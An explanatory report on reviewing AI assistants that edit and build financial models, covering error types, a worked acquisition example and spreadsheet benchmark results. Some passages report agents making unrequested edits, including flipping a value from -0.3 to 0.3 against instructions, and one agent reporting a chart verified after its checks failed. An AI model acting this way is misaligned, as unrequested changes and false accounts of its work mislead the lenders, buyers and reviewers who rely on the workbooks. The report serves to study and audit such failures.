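# Human review of AI assistants that edit financial models: error tolerance, supervision and audit

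## What does an AI assistant change in a financial model, and what counts as an error?

A financial model is a workbook that uses linked formulas to turn inputs and assumptions into financial results, though bank supervisors define "model" more narrowly. Banks use these workbooks to decide how much to lend, buyers use them to price companies, and finance teams use them to forecast cash and prepare reports. AI assistants, language-model systems that can read and change a workbook, now write formulas, alter assumptions and add sheets. Some of their mistakes produce an error message, but others produce an ordinary-looking number that a lender or buyer may act on.

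### The parts of a model

A workbook consists of sheets, each a grid of cells. Input cells hold typed values, such as an interest rate or a closing date. Formula cells calculate from other cells, often on other sheets. For example, a formula on the debt sheet might multiply the loan balance by the interest rate from the assumptions sheet. Changing one input therefore recalculates every formula that depends on it, including the outputs that people read, such as a company's value or its cash at year end.

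Most corporate models are built around three financial statements. The income statement reports revenue, costs and profit over a period. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given date, and the difference is shareholders' equity. The cash flow statement reports cash coming in and going out over a period. Profit feeds into equity, closing cash feeds into the balance sheet, and assets must equal liabilities plus equity in every period.

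Many models end in a discounted-cash-flow valuation. The analyst forecasts the cash a business will produce and converts each future amount into today's money. At a discount rate of 10%, for example, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. The sum of these amounts, including an estimate for the years beyond the forecast, is the enterprise value. Subtracting debt and adding cash gives the equity value, which is the value of the shares.

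### How an assistant reaches the workbook

Many users work with an AI assistant inside Excel. *AI in Excel* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), separates Microsoft's built-in tools from other companies' add-ons. Microsoft's own tool is Copilot in Excel, whose editing function Microsoft previously marketed as "Agent Mode". It opens in a mode that edits the workbook directly, and users can switch to a mode that drafts a plan first or one that only answers questions. The main add-ons are Anthropic's Claude for Excel and OpenAI's ChatGPT sidebar, described in *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*. The product name does not always identify the underlying system. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says that Copilot can run on either Claude or GPT models and that some users can switch between them.

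A second route is a chat product that returns a file. The Claude apps can create and edit Excel spreadsheets this way, as heise online's *Anthropic brings AI assistant Claude as an Excel add-in* notes. The user then has to compare the old file with the new one to find out what changed.

Coding agents edit the workbook with a program. OpenAI's agent Codex can work on an open Excel workbook through the ChatGPT add-in, using code and local files. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of 321 test tasks built from business spreadsheets, also runs AI models as coding agents. The agent inspects the sheets, writes a Python script, runs it, checks the output and submits the file. One script can change many cells at once, and the benchmark's tasks require changes to 593.5 cells on average.

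An *edit* is one requested change to a workbook, however many cells it touches. It may alter an input, a formula, the formatting or the structure (inserting rows, renaming or deleting sheets), or add a new sheet. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* lists nearly all of these as things Copilot can do. A single request often involves several kinds of change. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* includes a sample prompt for a downside case in which revenue drops 15%. Building that case could require a new input, revised formulas and a new sheet.

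Formatting can carry information. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of expert questions about whole workbooks, notes that a fill colour can mark a record as invalid, a comment can change how to read a value, and a filter can hide the rows that matter. An assistant that removes these changes what the workbook means, even if every number stays the same.

### A running example

In a hypothetical acquisition, the buyer's model has 12 sheets: assumptions, sources and uses of funds, revenue, costs, working capital, capital expenditure, tax, debt schedule, the three financial statements, and valuation. The parties planned to close the deal on 31 March 2027 but now expect to close on 30 June. An analyst asks the assistant to change the closing date to 30 June and update the debt schedule, which tracks borrowing, interest and repayment. The assistant changes 240 cells.

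Those 240 cells come from 20 decisions. A *decision* is a single choice within an edit that can be right or wrong, such as which row to link or which date convention to apply. Here, the assistant must decide whether the first repayment moves with the closing date or stays on its original date, whether the loan's final maturity moves, and whether the lender charges interest by the day or by the quarter. The analyst's request specifies none of these, and the loan agreement may specify only some.

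Each decision fills 12 cells on average, so a wrong one usually repeats along a row, and a count of wrong cells can exaggerate the number of mistakes. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) restates a rule he and Halverson had argued for in the 1990s, that an error should be counted once, in the cell where it occurs, even if copied cells repeat it and dependent cells inherit it.

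Two measures of accuracy can also give very different results for the same edit. *Cell accuracy* is the share of cells needing change that end with the correct value. *Workbook accuracy* is the share of finished workbooks in which every checked cell is correct. Suppose one of the 20 decisions is wrong and spoils its 12 cells, while the other 228 cells are right. Cell accuracy is then 95%, but the workbook fails. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports both measures and scores each output against a *reference workbook*, a correct version made by an expert.

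### Classes of error

Researchers have not agreed on one list of spreadsheet errors. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) attributes this to the different purposes that classifications serve. The widely used Panko–Halverson scheme first separates quantitative errors, which make a final value wrong, from qualitative errors, which leave the current result intact but make later errors more likely. It then divides quantitative errors into mechanical slips, faulty logic and omissions.

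That scheme suits research into how people make mistakes. Someone reviewing an AI's edit has only the finished file and the request, and often cannot tell whether a bad cell reference was a slip or a misunderstanding. Classifying errors by what is wrong in the workbook is more practical.

| Error | Example in the acquisition model |
|---|---|
| Wrong input | The closing date reads 30 July instead of 30 June |
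| Wrong reference | The interest formula takes the loan balance from the column before the right one |
| Typed number where a formula belongs | An interest cell holds 8.0 instead of balance times rate |
| Sign or unit error | Repayments increase the loan balance, or a figure in thousands enters a sum in millions |
| Omission | The loan moves to the new quarter but its arrangement fee stays in the old one |
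| Wrong method | Interest accrues on a 365-day year although the loan agreement specifies 360 |
| Unrequested change elsewhere | Revenue growth goes from 4% to 5%, which nobody asked for |

Modellers often complain about hard-coded numbers. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, told ICAEW that he once asked an agent for a formula to rationalise 1,000 rows of data. It built 1,000 different formulas, all containing fixed numbers, so nobody could copy or reuse them. Mistyping may deserve less attention than it gets, because *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes it as quite rare even in experiments where people build the spreadsheets.

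The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* use a finer list of ten error types, drawn from real errors in financial models and accounting workbooks. Several are varieties of wrong reference, such as broken links between sheets and lookups that search the wrong range. The list has no entry for omissions or unrequested changes, because it describes faults that experts planted for the agent to repair. An assistant can also add faults of its own. In one task the agent had only to correct font colours in a 13-sheet valuation of the software company Atlassian, where blue marks typed inputs, black marks formulas and green marks links to other sheets. It skipped the required colour corrections, rewrote formulas it had not been asked to change, and changed one cell from -0.3 to 0.3. A reviewer who checked only font colours would have missed the changed value. OpenAI acknowledges that its add-in may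 accidentally change or delete data when a request is unclear.

Whether a result is an error sometimes depends on which definition is used. In a *SpreadsheetBench 2* model of Procter & Gamble, the agent calculated the ratio of debt to equity by copying the numerator of a neighbouring formula, which added short-term to long-term borrowings. One cell came out at 0.4591. The experts who built the reference workbook counted only long-term borrowings, and their value for that cell is 0.2265, so the agent's result is an error here. Many analysts do include short-term debt in this ratio, however, and some firms would accept the agent's formula. A firm therefore has to write down its conventions before it can count errors.

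### Visible errors and silent ones

Excel flags some errors automatically. A formula that refers to a deleted cell returns #REF!, and one that tries to do arithmetic on text returns #VALUE!. These codes spread to every dependent formula. One debugging task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* uses a buyout model of the software company Amdocs. The model opens on a returns table where #REF! fills most of the cells, including every figure for the investor's gain. Errors like these are too obvious to miss, although finding the cause may take a while.

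A silent error leaves a plausible number. In a buyout model of Monro, an American chain of car-repair shops, two lines of the balance sheet drew on the same source cells, so the model counted one lease liability twice. The agent noticed this double count but didn't fix it, though it repaired two others. One affected cell showed a plausible 1,259.34, where the reference workbook has 1,094.14.

A number typed in place of a formula can be even harder to spot, because it is correct at first. If the assistant types 8.0 into an interest cell, the model gives the right answer until someone changes the loan or the rate. Panko notes that the psychologist James Reason called such faults latent errors.

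The acquisition model shows how widely a silent error can affect a model. The buyer borrows $400 million at 8% a year, repays nothing in 2027 and pays tax at 25%. Interest for each quarter is the opening loan balance times 2%, or $8 million. The deal closes on 30 June, so interest should begin in the third quarter. But the assistant's interest formula takes the opening balance from one column too far to the left. For the third quarter, it uses the balance at the start of the second, before the buyer had borrowed anything, and returns zero.

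The zero does not stand out because the two quarters before it are also zero. The formula is the same along the whole row, so a search for inconsistent formulas finds nothing. The missing $8 million carries through from the debt schedule to the income statement, where profit before tax is $8 million too high and profit after tax is $6 million too high. The cash flow statement starts from profit after tax, so year-end cash is also $6 million too high. The balance sheet still balances because cash and equity are overstated by the same amount. The valuation sheet then adds the overstated cash.

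| $ million | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, third quarter of 2027 | 8 | 0 |
| Interest, whole of 2027 | 16 | 8 |
| Cash, 31 December 2027 | 20 | 26 |
| Enterprise value | 900 | 900 |
| Debt | 400 | 400 |
| Equity value | 520 | 526 |

Enterprise value stays put because the cash flows behind it exclude interest. Equity value is about 1.2% too high.

Whether that matters depends on the use. A *material error* is one that would change what a user of the model decides or reports. Panko and Halverson suggested judging an error's size either by its percentage effect on the final value or by whether someone would have decided differently without it. These two tests can give different results. A buyer preparing a first offer might ignore a 1.2% error. But if the lender requires at least $25 million of cash at year end, the faulty model shows that the requirement is met when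 the correct model shows a breach.

### Own check, independent review and audit

The analyst who instructed the assistant usually checks the result first. This is quick, and the analyst knows what the request meant. But the check is poor at catching misunderstandings that the analyst shares. For example, an analyst who wrongly believes that repayments keep their calendar dates will approve a schedule that leaves those dates unchanged.

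An assistant's review of its own work is not an independent check. Microsoft says Copilot reviews its results and evaluates whether they match the user's intent, but such reviews can go wrong. In one *SpreadsheetBench 2* charting task, an agent tried three times to verify its chart and got negative or empty results each time, then reported that all four data series were present.

*Independent review* is a check by someone who neither made the edit nor instructed the assistant. *SpreadsheetBench 2* used a strict form of it to validate its own tasks. Two finance professionals who had not worked on a task attempted it using only the instruction and the input workbook, before looking at the reference solution. Experienced finance staff had written the tasks, yet 96 of the 321 released had needed repair; the reviewers were looking for unclear instructions as well as faulty workbooks. Starting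 from the request also helps because, as Panko warns, people who examine only the spreadsheet are likely to miss many errors, since a planning mistake may leave no trace in the file. In the acquisition model, the reviewer needs the loan agreement as well as the workbook.

Software can help with either check. An *automated check* is a fixed rule that gives the same result every time, such as a test that the balance sheet balances. A second AI assistant asked to look for mistakes does not meet that definition. Schnoor warns that an agent given the same problem three times will produce three different solutions.

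The *detection rate* of a review is the share of a model's errors that the reviewer finds. *Residual error* is the chance that a material error remains after review, and *error tolerance* is the highest residual error that a firm accepts for a given use. A firm can accept a higher residual error in a rough first bid than in a figure in published accounts.

An after-the-fact audit takes place once the firm has relied on the model. The auditor tests whether the numbers were right and whether the earlier checks took place and worked. An audit can lead to a correction, but it cannot stop a loan that the bank has already made. It depends on records, above all a *change log*, which lists each changed cell, its old and new contents, when it changed, and which person or system changed it. Claude for Excel can keep a history of its actions on a separate "Claude Log" sheet, but that sheet is in the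 same workbook, so a later user or the assistant itself could alter it.

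## How accurate are AI edits to existing workbooks?

AI assistants get most cells right but often leave at least one error in the file. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026), the best of eight models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (tested in March 2026), produced a fully correct result on 34.89% of tasks. A newer system has since reached about 51%.

### How the test works

The benchmark has four kinds of task. In financial-modelling tasks, the agent fills in missing parts of a large model. In template tasks, it does the same on a smaller scale. In debugging tasks, it repairs faults in an existing workbook, and in chart tasks, it draws a chart from the data.

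| Task | Number of tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 |
| Template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 |

Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks. They built the reference workbooks from company reports and filings, then removed parts of each workbook or planted errors in it, and wrote an instruction for the agent. Each task had to have a single right answer that someone could reach from the instruction and the file alone.

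In one financial-modelling task, the agent receives a workbook that lacks several formulas, including those for tax and transport costs. Without them, the cash flow statement shows a profit after tax of $28.1 million for the first forecast year, compared with $18.4 million in the reference workbook. Adding the formulas changes the cash flow statement even though the agent never edits it directly. The benchmark's count of cells to change appears to include such recalculated cells, because it covers every cell whose value or formula differs between the starting file and the reference workbook.

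All eight models used the same tools and had up to 50 turns per task. The prompt included instructions to leave filled cells alone unless the task required a change, and to check the output before submitting it. The unrequested changes to the Atlassian valuation, described in the previous section, happened despite the first instruction.

Cell accuracy covers only the cells that needed changing, so it doesn't reflect damage elsewhere in the workbook. Workbook accuracy requires every cell in the file to match, including those the agent should have left alone.

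Charts have a looser standard. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues on the project's website, *SpreadsheetBench*, an AI judge compares each chart with a checklist, and a score above 70 counts as correct. The headline figure of 34.89% includes 15 charts. Without charts, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97 of 297 tasks, or 33%. On financial modelling and debugging, the two kinds of task with large multi-sheet workbooks, it completed 46 of 200, or 23%.

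### Why so few workbooks pass

Every model in the test had far higher cell accuracy than workbook accuracy.

| Model | Modelling: cells | Modelling: workbooks | Debugging: cells | Debugging: workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.69% | 34% | 50.38% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.07% | 33% | 39.07% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.26% | 31% | 41.86% | 7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.44% | 22% | 29.06% | 7% |
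| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.78% | 7% | 28.71% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.86% | 15% | 19.48% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 69.59% | 10% | 24.06% | 3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.05% | 8% | 16.76% | 4% |

A workbook passes only if every decision in it is right, so larger jobs have more chances to fail. Template tasks, for example, require far fewer changes than financial modelling. Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.97% of cells right on template tasks, barely more than in financial modelling, but 52.58% of its template workbooks passed, compared with 34% of its financial models.

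Most of the work in the failed financial modelling workbooks was correct. The 34 workbooks that passed had all their target cells right, so the other 66 must have averaged about 84% for the overall average to be 89.69%. The Procter & Gamble model, where the agent used the wrong definition of debt in one ratio, failed with 88% of its cells right.

Debugging failures were more serious. The same calculation for the 88 failed workbooks gives an average of about 44%, so on average more than half of the cells needing repair were still wrong when the agent submitted the file. Someone reviewing a model that an AI completed is looking for a few mistakes in mostly sound work, but someone reviewing an AI repair should assume that many of the original faults remain.

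Small differences between models may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully repaired ten workbooks and GPT-5.2 eight, although DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected a smaller share of cells. The researchers published no error bars, citing the cost of repeated runs. With 100 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's score of 12% is about 7% to 20%. The interval for its 34% score in financial modelling is about 25% to 44%.

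### Which planted errors the models repair

In a debugging task, the agent must find the errors itself. In one such task, it is told to "audit and fix this file thoroughly" and given a list of the kinds of error the file might contain. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports cell accuracy for each of its ten error types.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 86.6% | 20.3% | 39.9% |
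| Misconfigured lookup | 57.6% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| Reference that shifts wrongly, or fails to shift, when copied | 56.5% | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| Inconsistent colour | 48.5% | 61.9% | 39.4% |
| Mixed units | 45.0% | 31.9% | 20.9% |
| Broken or missing link between sheets | 43.7% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Double counting | 40.3% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Number typed into a formula | 39.5% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
| Average over the wrong range | 27.3% | 37.7% | 17.9% |
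| Error code such as #REF! | 18.4% | 22.3% | 11.0% |

Agents score lowest on repairing the most visible errors. To repair a #REF!, the agent must work out which cell the formula used to refer to, often on another sheet. Leaving such an error unrepaired is less dangerous for a firm than leaving a less visible one, since nobody is likely to rely on a cell that shows an error code.

Silent errors matter more, such as the one in the acquisition model, where the interest formula reads the loan balance from the wrong column. The closest error types in the table are faulty links between sheets and references that go wrong when copied, for which Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 44% and 57% of the affected cells, respectively. Asking an assistant to audit the debt schedule might therefore uncover the error, but a report of no errors would be weak evidence that the schedule is right.

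These figures are not detection rates, because a single planted error can affect one cell or several hundred, and an agent may find an error without repairing it, as happened with the lease liability in the Monro model. If the error types are spread evenly over the 100 debugging tasks, each figure is based on only about ten workbooks, so Claude's large lead on wrong signs might shrink in a bigger sample. The models seem to have different strengths, and two together might repair more than either alone, but the published results don't include that combination.

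### What goes wrong during an edit

The researchers read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs and identified six causes of failure, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assign each failed run to one main cause. The two most common were inspecting the workbook too little before editing and changing the wrong cells. Because a Claude product classified a Claude model's failures, the exact share for each cause is somewhat uncertain, but the published case studies fit the pattern.

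In the clearest case, an agent had to fill six groups of empty cells in a banking model. It wrote the formulas from general financial knowledge and did not use the other rows as a guide, though they would have shown how the workbook's formulas worked. For book value per share, it used the textbook definition, total equity divided by the number of shares, but its cell references did not match the workbook's layout.

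Only 3 of the 73 target cells ended up correct. The agent also broke existing formulas by filling cells that had to stay empty for those formulas to work. One cell returned #VALUE! instead of 0.0236. A reviewer who read the agent's description of its formulas would have found nothing wrong with them. To catch the error, the reviewer has to follow each reference to the row it points to.

More inspection does not guarantee a better result. In debugging, both Claude Opus 4.6 and the much weaker MiniMax M2.5 spent over 60% of their steps reading the workbook. What the agent reads, and whether it correctly identifies how the sheets depend on each other, probably matters more than how long it spends reading.

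An agent can recover from a mistake and still produce a faulty workbook. The researchers looked at tasks where an agent made an error along the way, such as a script that crashed or a wrong intermediate result. In financial modelling, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one such error in 47% of those tasks, but only 9% ended with a correct workbook. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 50% and 45%. A log that shows an assistant fixing its own errors is therefore hard to interpret without evidence of how well that system performs.

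### Commercial add-ins

Most finance staff use a product rather than a research set-up, so *SpreadsheetBench 2* includes a small test of four products: Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel, Kimi Sheet and GLM in Excel. Human operators gave each product the instruction and input file for 30 tasks, ten each from financial modelling, debugging and charts. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%. None of the products beat the underlying models in the researchers' set-up.

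Thirty tasks are too few to rank the products, and the researchers describe this set as challenging. The operators also supplied only the instruction. An analyst at work would normally answer questions and ask for corrections, which could raise the success rate. The result still gives a firm no reason to assume that an add-in is more accurate than the model it uses.

The software around a model can greatly affect its workbook accuracy. The researchers ran one model, GLM-5, in four coding-agent set-ups on 50 tasks. Cell accuracy varied by about four percentage points. Workbook accuracy was 15.45% in their own set-up and 14.20% in Claude Code, but 8.66% in both Cline and Kilo Code. A model's score therefore may not hold for a product that uses it.

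### Reading a spreadsheet correctly

An assistant has to understand a workbook before editing it. In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) tested only how well models read spreadsheets. They copied the layouts of eight real private-equity spreadsheets, filled them with invented companies and figures, and made two variants of each. Ten model configurations then each answered about 500 questions, such as how many funds a file covers or what the average company was worth at purchase.

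The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of questions correctly. On the largest file, which held 152 companies in eight funds, the average across all models was 48.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82% on that file, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with extended reasoning, fell to 55%.

Scores also varied between files of similar size. Two variants of another file each held about 59 companies in five funds, but the average score was 86.2% on one and 55.2% on the other. The variants differed in layout, for instance in whether average values appeared under each fund, so an assistant that performs well on one firm's template may do worse on another's.

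Accuracy also varied by type of question. The three best models got 93.6% of simple lookups right, but only 66.7% of questions that involved counting companies or investments in each fund. On the hardest question, which asked for the median of a debt ratio across all funds, their accuracy was 33.3%.

Some of these failures matter less inside Excel. The models in this test received the spreadsheet as plain text and had to do the arithmetic themselves, whereas an assistant in Excel can write a formula and let Excel calculate the median. But if the assistant misreads the layout, for example by putting a company in the wrong fund, it will write a working formula over the wrong rows.

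The scoring was also lenient by the standards of finance. Ravnik and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the correct value, so the overstated equity value in the acquisition model would have counted as correct.

Scores also depend on the model's settings. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. A firm that relies on a published score needs to know whether its staff use the same setting.

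### Scores for newer systems

The models in both papers date from early 2026 or before, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger ones since. At least one later score is available for the same tasks. *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report from September, puts WPS AI's spreadsheet agent first on the *SpreadsheetBench 2* leaderboard with 50.86%. This is a clear improvement on 34.89%, but about half of the tasks remain unsolved. The report gives no breakdown by task type, so the gain in debugging is unknown. It compares the agent with the March results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

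Scores from other tests don't directly measure how accurately AI edits existing workbooks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.67% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), but that benchmark tests building financial models rather than editing someone else's. On a separate finance test, Vals AI compared partial credit with a rule that every part of an answer must be right. Scores fell substantially under the stricter rule, and the strongest model reached 50.88%. The gap between mostly right and entirely right answers evidently appears on more than one benchmark.

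Vendors' claims often rest on easier tasks. The first version of SpreadsheetBench uses 912 questions from online Excel forums, many of which need only one formula or a small change. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites scores on it of 45.5% for ChatGPT's agent and 20.0% for Copilot. By February 2026 Decide, a Nigerian start-up, had solved 330 of 400 verified tasks, or 82.5%, according to iAfrica's *Nigerian Startup Decide Ranks Fourth Globally in AI Spreadsheet Benchmark*. Buyers should ask which version a "SpreadsheetBench" score refers to.

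Models can rank differently on different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on *SpreadsheetBench 2* but lost to it on OpenAI's internal test of investment-banking tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning* lists average scores on the internal test of 0.641 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.684 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.873 for the newer GPT-5.4. OpenAI designed and ran this test to launch its own product, so the figures need independent confirmation.

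### How far the results apply to real work

Exact matching can reject work that a firm would accept. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may miss equivalent solutions written differently, and the Procter & Gamble debt ratio depended on a choice of convention. Scoring can also be too lenient. Because cell accuracy compares calculated values, a typed number may pass where a formula belongs if it is currently correct.

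Neither measure separates material errors from trivial ones. A workbook fails whether the wrong cell is a minor ratio or the purchase price, so the share of failed workbooks could considerably overstate how often an AI edit would mislead a lender or buyer. The results table also includes no human analysts, so it offers no direct comparison with the people whose work the assistants might replace.

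Ma and colleagues list 15 contributors to *SpreadsheetBench 2*, ten of them from the companies Shortcut, AfterQuery and Aptura. Shortcut sells a spreadsheet agent that runs on Claude, according to an Anthropic customer case study. A company that sells spreadsheet AI or supplies expert data may benefit from a test on which general-purpose models do poorly. This is not evidence of bias, and other researchers can download the tasks and repeat the work. Because the tasks are public, however, developers may also train later systems on them, which would inflate the scores.

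The acquisition edit involves 240 cells, more than the benchmark's average template task and far fewer than its average financial-modelling task. If only size mattered, Claude Opus 4.6 might complete such an edit without error 34% to 53% of the time. But the benchmark's financial-modelling instructions average about 700 words and allow only one right answer, while the analyst's one-sentence request leaves several decisions to the assistant.

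## Are the models that AI builds from scratch fit to use?

Models that AI builds from scratch are rarely fit to use without further work. In the most recent large test, from October 2026, the best AI agent built an acceptable workbook on 16% of tasks. In a study from April, bankers rated no AI output ready to send, although they would usually have worked from the draft rather than start again. An agent has to decide more when it builds a model than when it edits one, because there are no existing rows to show how the formulas should run or where the inputs belong.

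### What a workbook must do to pass

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a complete financial model. The tasks cover 16 types of model, including company valuations, debt schedules and retirement calculators. The agent starts with a workbook that contains only instructions, assumptions, a list of questions with blank answer cells and sometimes supporting data. It has to build the model and link each answer to it. The experts who wrote the tasks rated 50 of them medium-hard or hard, and estimated that the longest would take 33 hours for a modeller with about three years' experience.

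A workbook fails if any answer is wrong or missing, or if the agent typed it in instead of calculating it, even if it is correct. The workbook must also follow professional conventions, which the researchers set out in a rubric of 129 criteria. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of model, so each task uses between 105 and 126. One criterion requires a single labelled date that drives every period in the model, and another bans typed numbers inside formulas. A workbook can still pass if it breaks up to eight criteria, including at most one of the 12 most important.

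The agents did not see the rubric, but they received a short set of house standards, like those a firm might give new staff, on things such as number formats and whether costs appear as negatives. An AI judge graded 109 of the criteria. It missed real faults more often than it reported false ones, so the published pass rates are probably too high.

The researchers tested eight models: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. They ran them in the vendors' apps, in coding agents, in Excel add-ins and in a set-up of their own, for a total of about 20 combinations. Each combination had one attempt at each of 101 tasks. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex passed the most tasks, at 16% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 24%), and many combinations passed none.

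The agents did better when judged only on their numerical answers. The most accurate one answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% (nine of 20) of the hard ones. Agents did best on tasks with a standard method. In bond pricing and comparisons of budgets with actual results, most agents got all or nearly all answers right, even on hard tasks.

The human pass rate is unknown. The researchers decided against measuring it, arguing that it would depend too much on the modellers' experience, the time allowed and whether anyone reviewed their work first. They also did not grade the experts' own solutions on the full rubric, because the experts had built them to supply correct answers, not to be presentable. Many workbooks now in use at banks might fail the same test, so the 16% shows how far agents are from a written standard, not how they compare with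 people.

Researchers at Columbia Business School, ESB Reutlingen and the company TensorBlock carried out the work with funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Laude Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the test. A low headline figure benefits neither company, so any influence would be more of a concern in the ranking of vendors. When the researchers regraded three agents with a Claude judge instead of a GPT one, the ranking of those three did not change.

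### A daily model with 130 questions

In one task, DayMonthYear, the agent must forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow for each of 3,653 days, add the days up into months and years, value the company from its monthly cash flows, and answer 130 questions. The experts rated it medium-hard and estimated that it takes about nine hours. No single step is hard, but the task is difficult because at every step the agent can take a shortcut that produces a believable number.

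The first shortcut is to treat every month as the same length. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the annual $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both, so its monthly figures don't match its daily ones.

Weekends cause a similar problem. The instructions give some costs as a daily average, although the company pays them only from Monday to Friday. An average of $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the model should charge $140 each weekday. An agent that charges $100 each weekday understates the cost by $200 a week for ten years.

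The business must be valued as of 20 July 2027. Excel's standard discounting function would give its value on 31 December 2026, so the agent must then roll the result forward by 201 days. At a 10% discount rate, omitting this step would undervalue the business by about 5%. That error is four times the one in the acquisition model's equity value, yet the valuation would still look reasonable.

The last difficulty is that the discount rate depends on the value of the shares, which the model is meant to calculate. The rate is an average of the returns that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by the value of the shares and the debt. Suppose the company has $40 million of debt at 6% after tax, and shareholders require 12%. A first guess that the shares are worth $60 million gives a rate of 9.6%. If the model then values the shares at $80 million, the rate should have been 10%, which lowers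 the value. The model has to repeat the calculation until the share value it produces matches the one used to set the rate. An agent that stops after one round reports a valuation inconsistent with its discount rate.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork app, answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents gave the same wrong answer when asked how much cash had come in from share capital. They reported the total balance of 933.6 million instead of the 26.4 million received. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Excel add-in built the daily balance sheet incorrectly and got the cash figure wrong by about 47 million. Kimi K3, running in the researchers' set-up, built a model with 120 months instead of a daily one.

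Even the fully correct workbook failed. Fable 5.1 had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. Each fault breaches one of the 12 most important criteria, and the pass rule allows only one such breach. Outside the researchers' own set-up, 11 of 14 agents built a fixed timeline on this task.

A fixed timeline does no harm until a date changes, as the closing date does in the acquisition model. If every period depends on one labelled cell that holds the closing date, changing that cell makes many of the necessary updates. If the dates are typed in across the sheets, someone has to find and change each one, and could make a mistake each time. Under the Panko–Halverson scheme, typing in the dates is a qualitative error because the current result is right.

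### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted the failures by main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | The model pays the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | The company repays debt only from cash while an agreed credit line goes unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | The agent leaves every answer cell blank |
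| Building error | 11% | A loan has 45 quarterly payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | The share of customers using a product grows past 100% |

The mix of failures differs between stronger and weaker agents. Among the 12 agents that use Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement account for 85% of failures, and building and delivery errors for 13%. Among the eight that use Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen, the figures are 52% and 47%.

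Stronger agents make far fewer building and delivery errors than weaker ones, but no fewer misreadings and errors of judgement. The latter therefore form a larger share of a smaller total, which doesn't mean that stronger agents read worse. For example, if both groups had 52 failures from misreading or poor judgement, the weaker agents would have another 47 from building and delivery, and the stronger agents only about eight.

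Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A broken formula returns an error code, a badly built balance sheet doesn't balance, and a faulty script crashes. An agent that recalculates its workbook can see and fix these problems. A misreading produces no such errors, because the agent has built a working model of the wrong thing. The agent's own checks seldom catch this, since most of them only compare parts of the workbook with each other.

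The comparison may understate how often weaker agents misread the task, because each failed workbook is classified under one main cause. A blank workbook counts as a delivery failure even if the agent also misunderstood the task. Stronger agents may therefore have improved at reading tasks after all.

Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the misreadings. The researchers revised the wording to remove the ambiguities they found, but they may have missed some. The same may be true of some errors of judgement. In one, an agent compared gross profit including other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Most accountants would call that a mistake, but an instruction to use the same definition for both figures might have prevented it.

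### Correct answers in unusable models

A workbook can show the right number even when its formula is wrong. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, describes a Claude agent that had to calculate earnings over the previous four quarters. Its formula summed a range that was off by one, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the answers were still right. New figures could have exposed the error. In another task, a trading simulation with over 1,000 rows, Claude calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in, so a reviewer had no formulas to follow.

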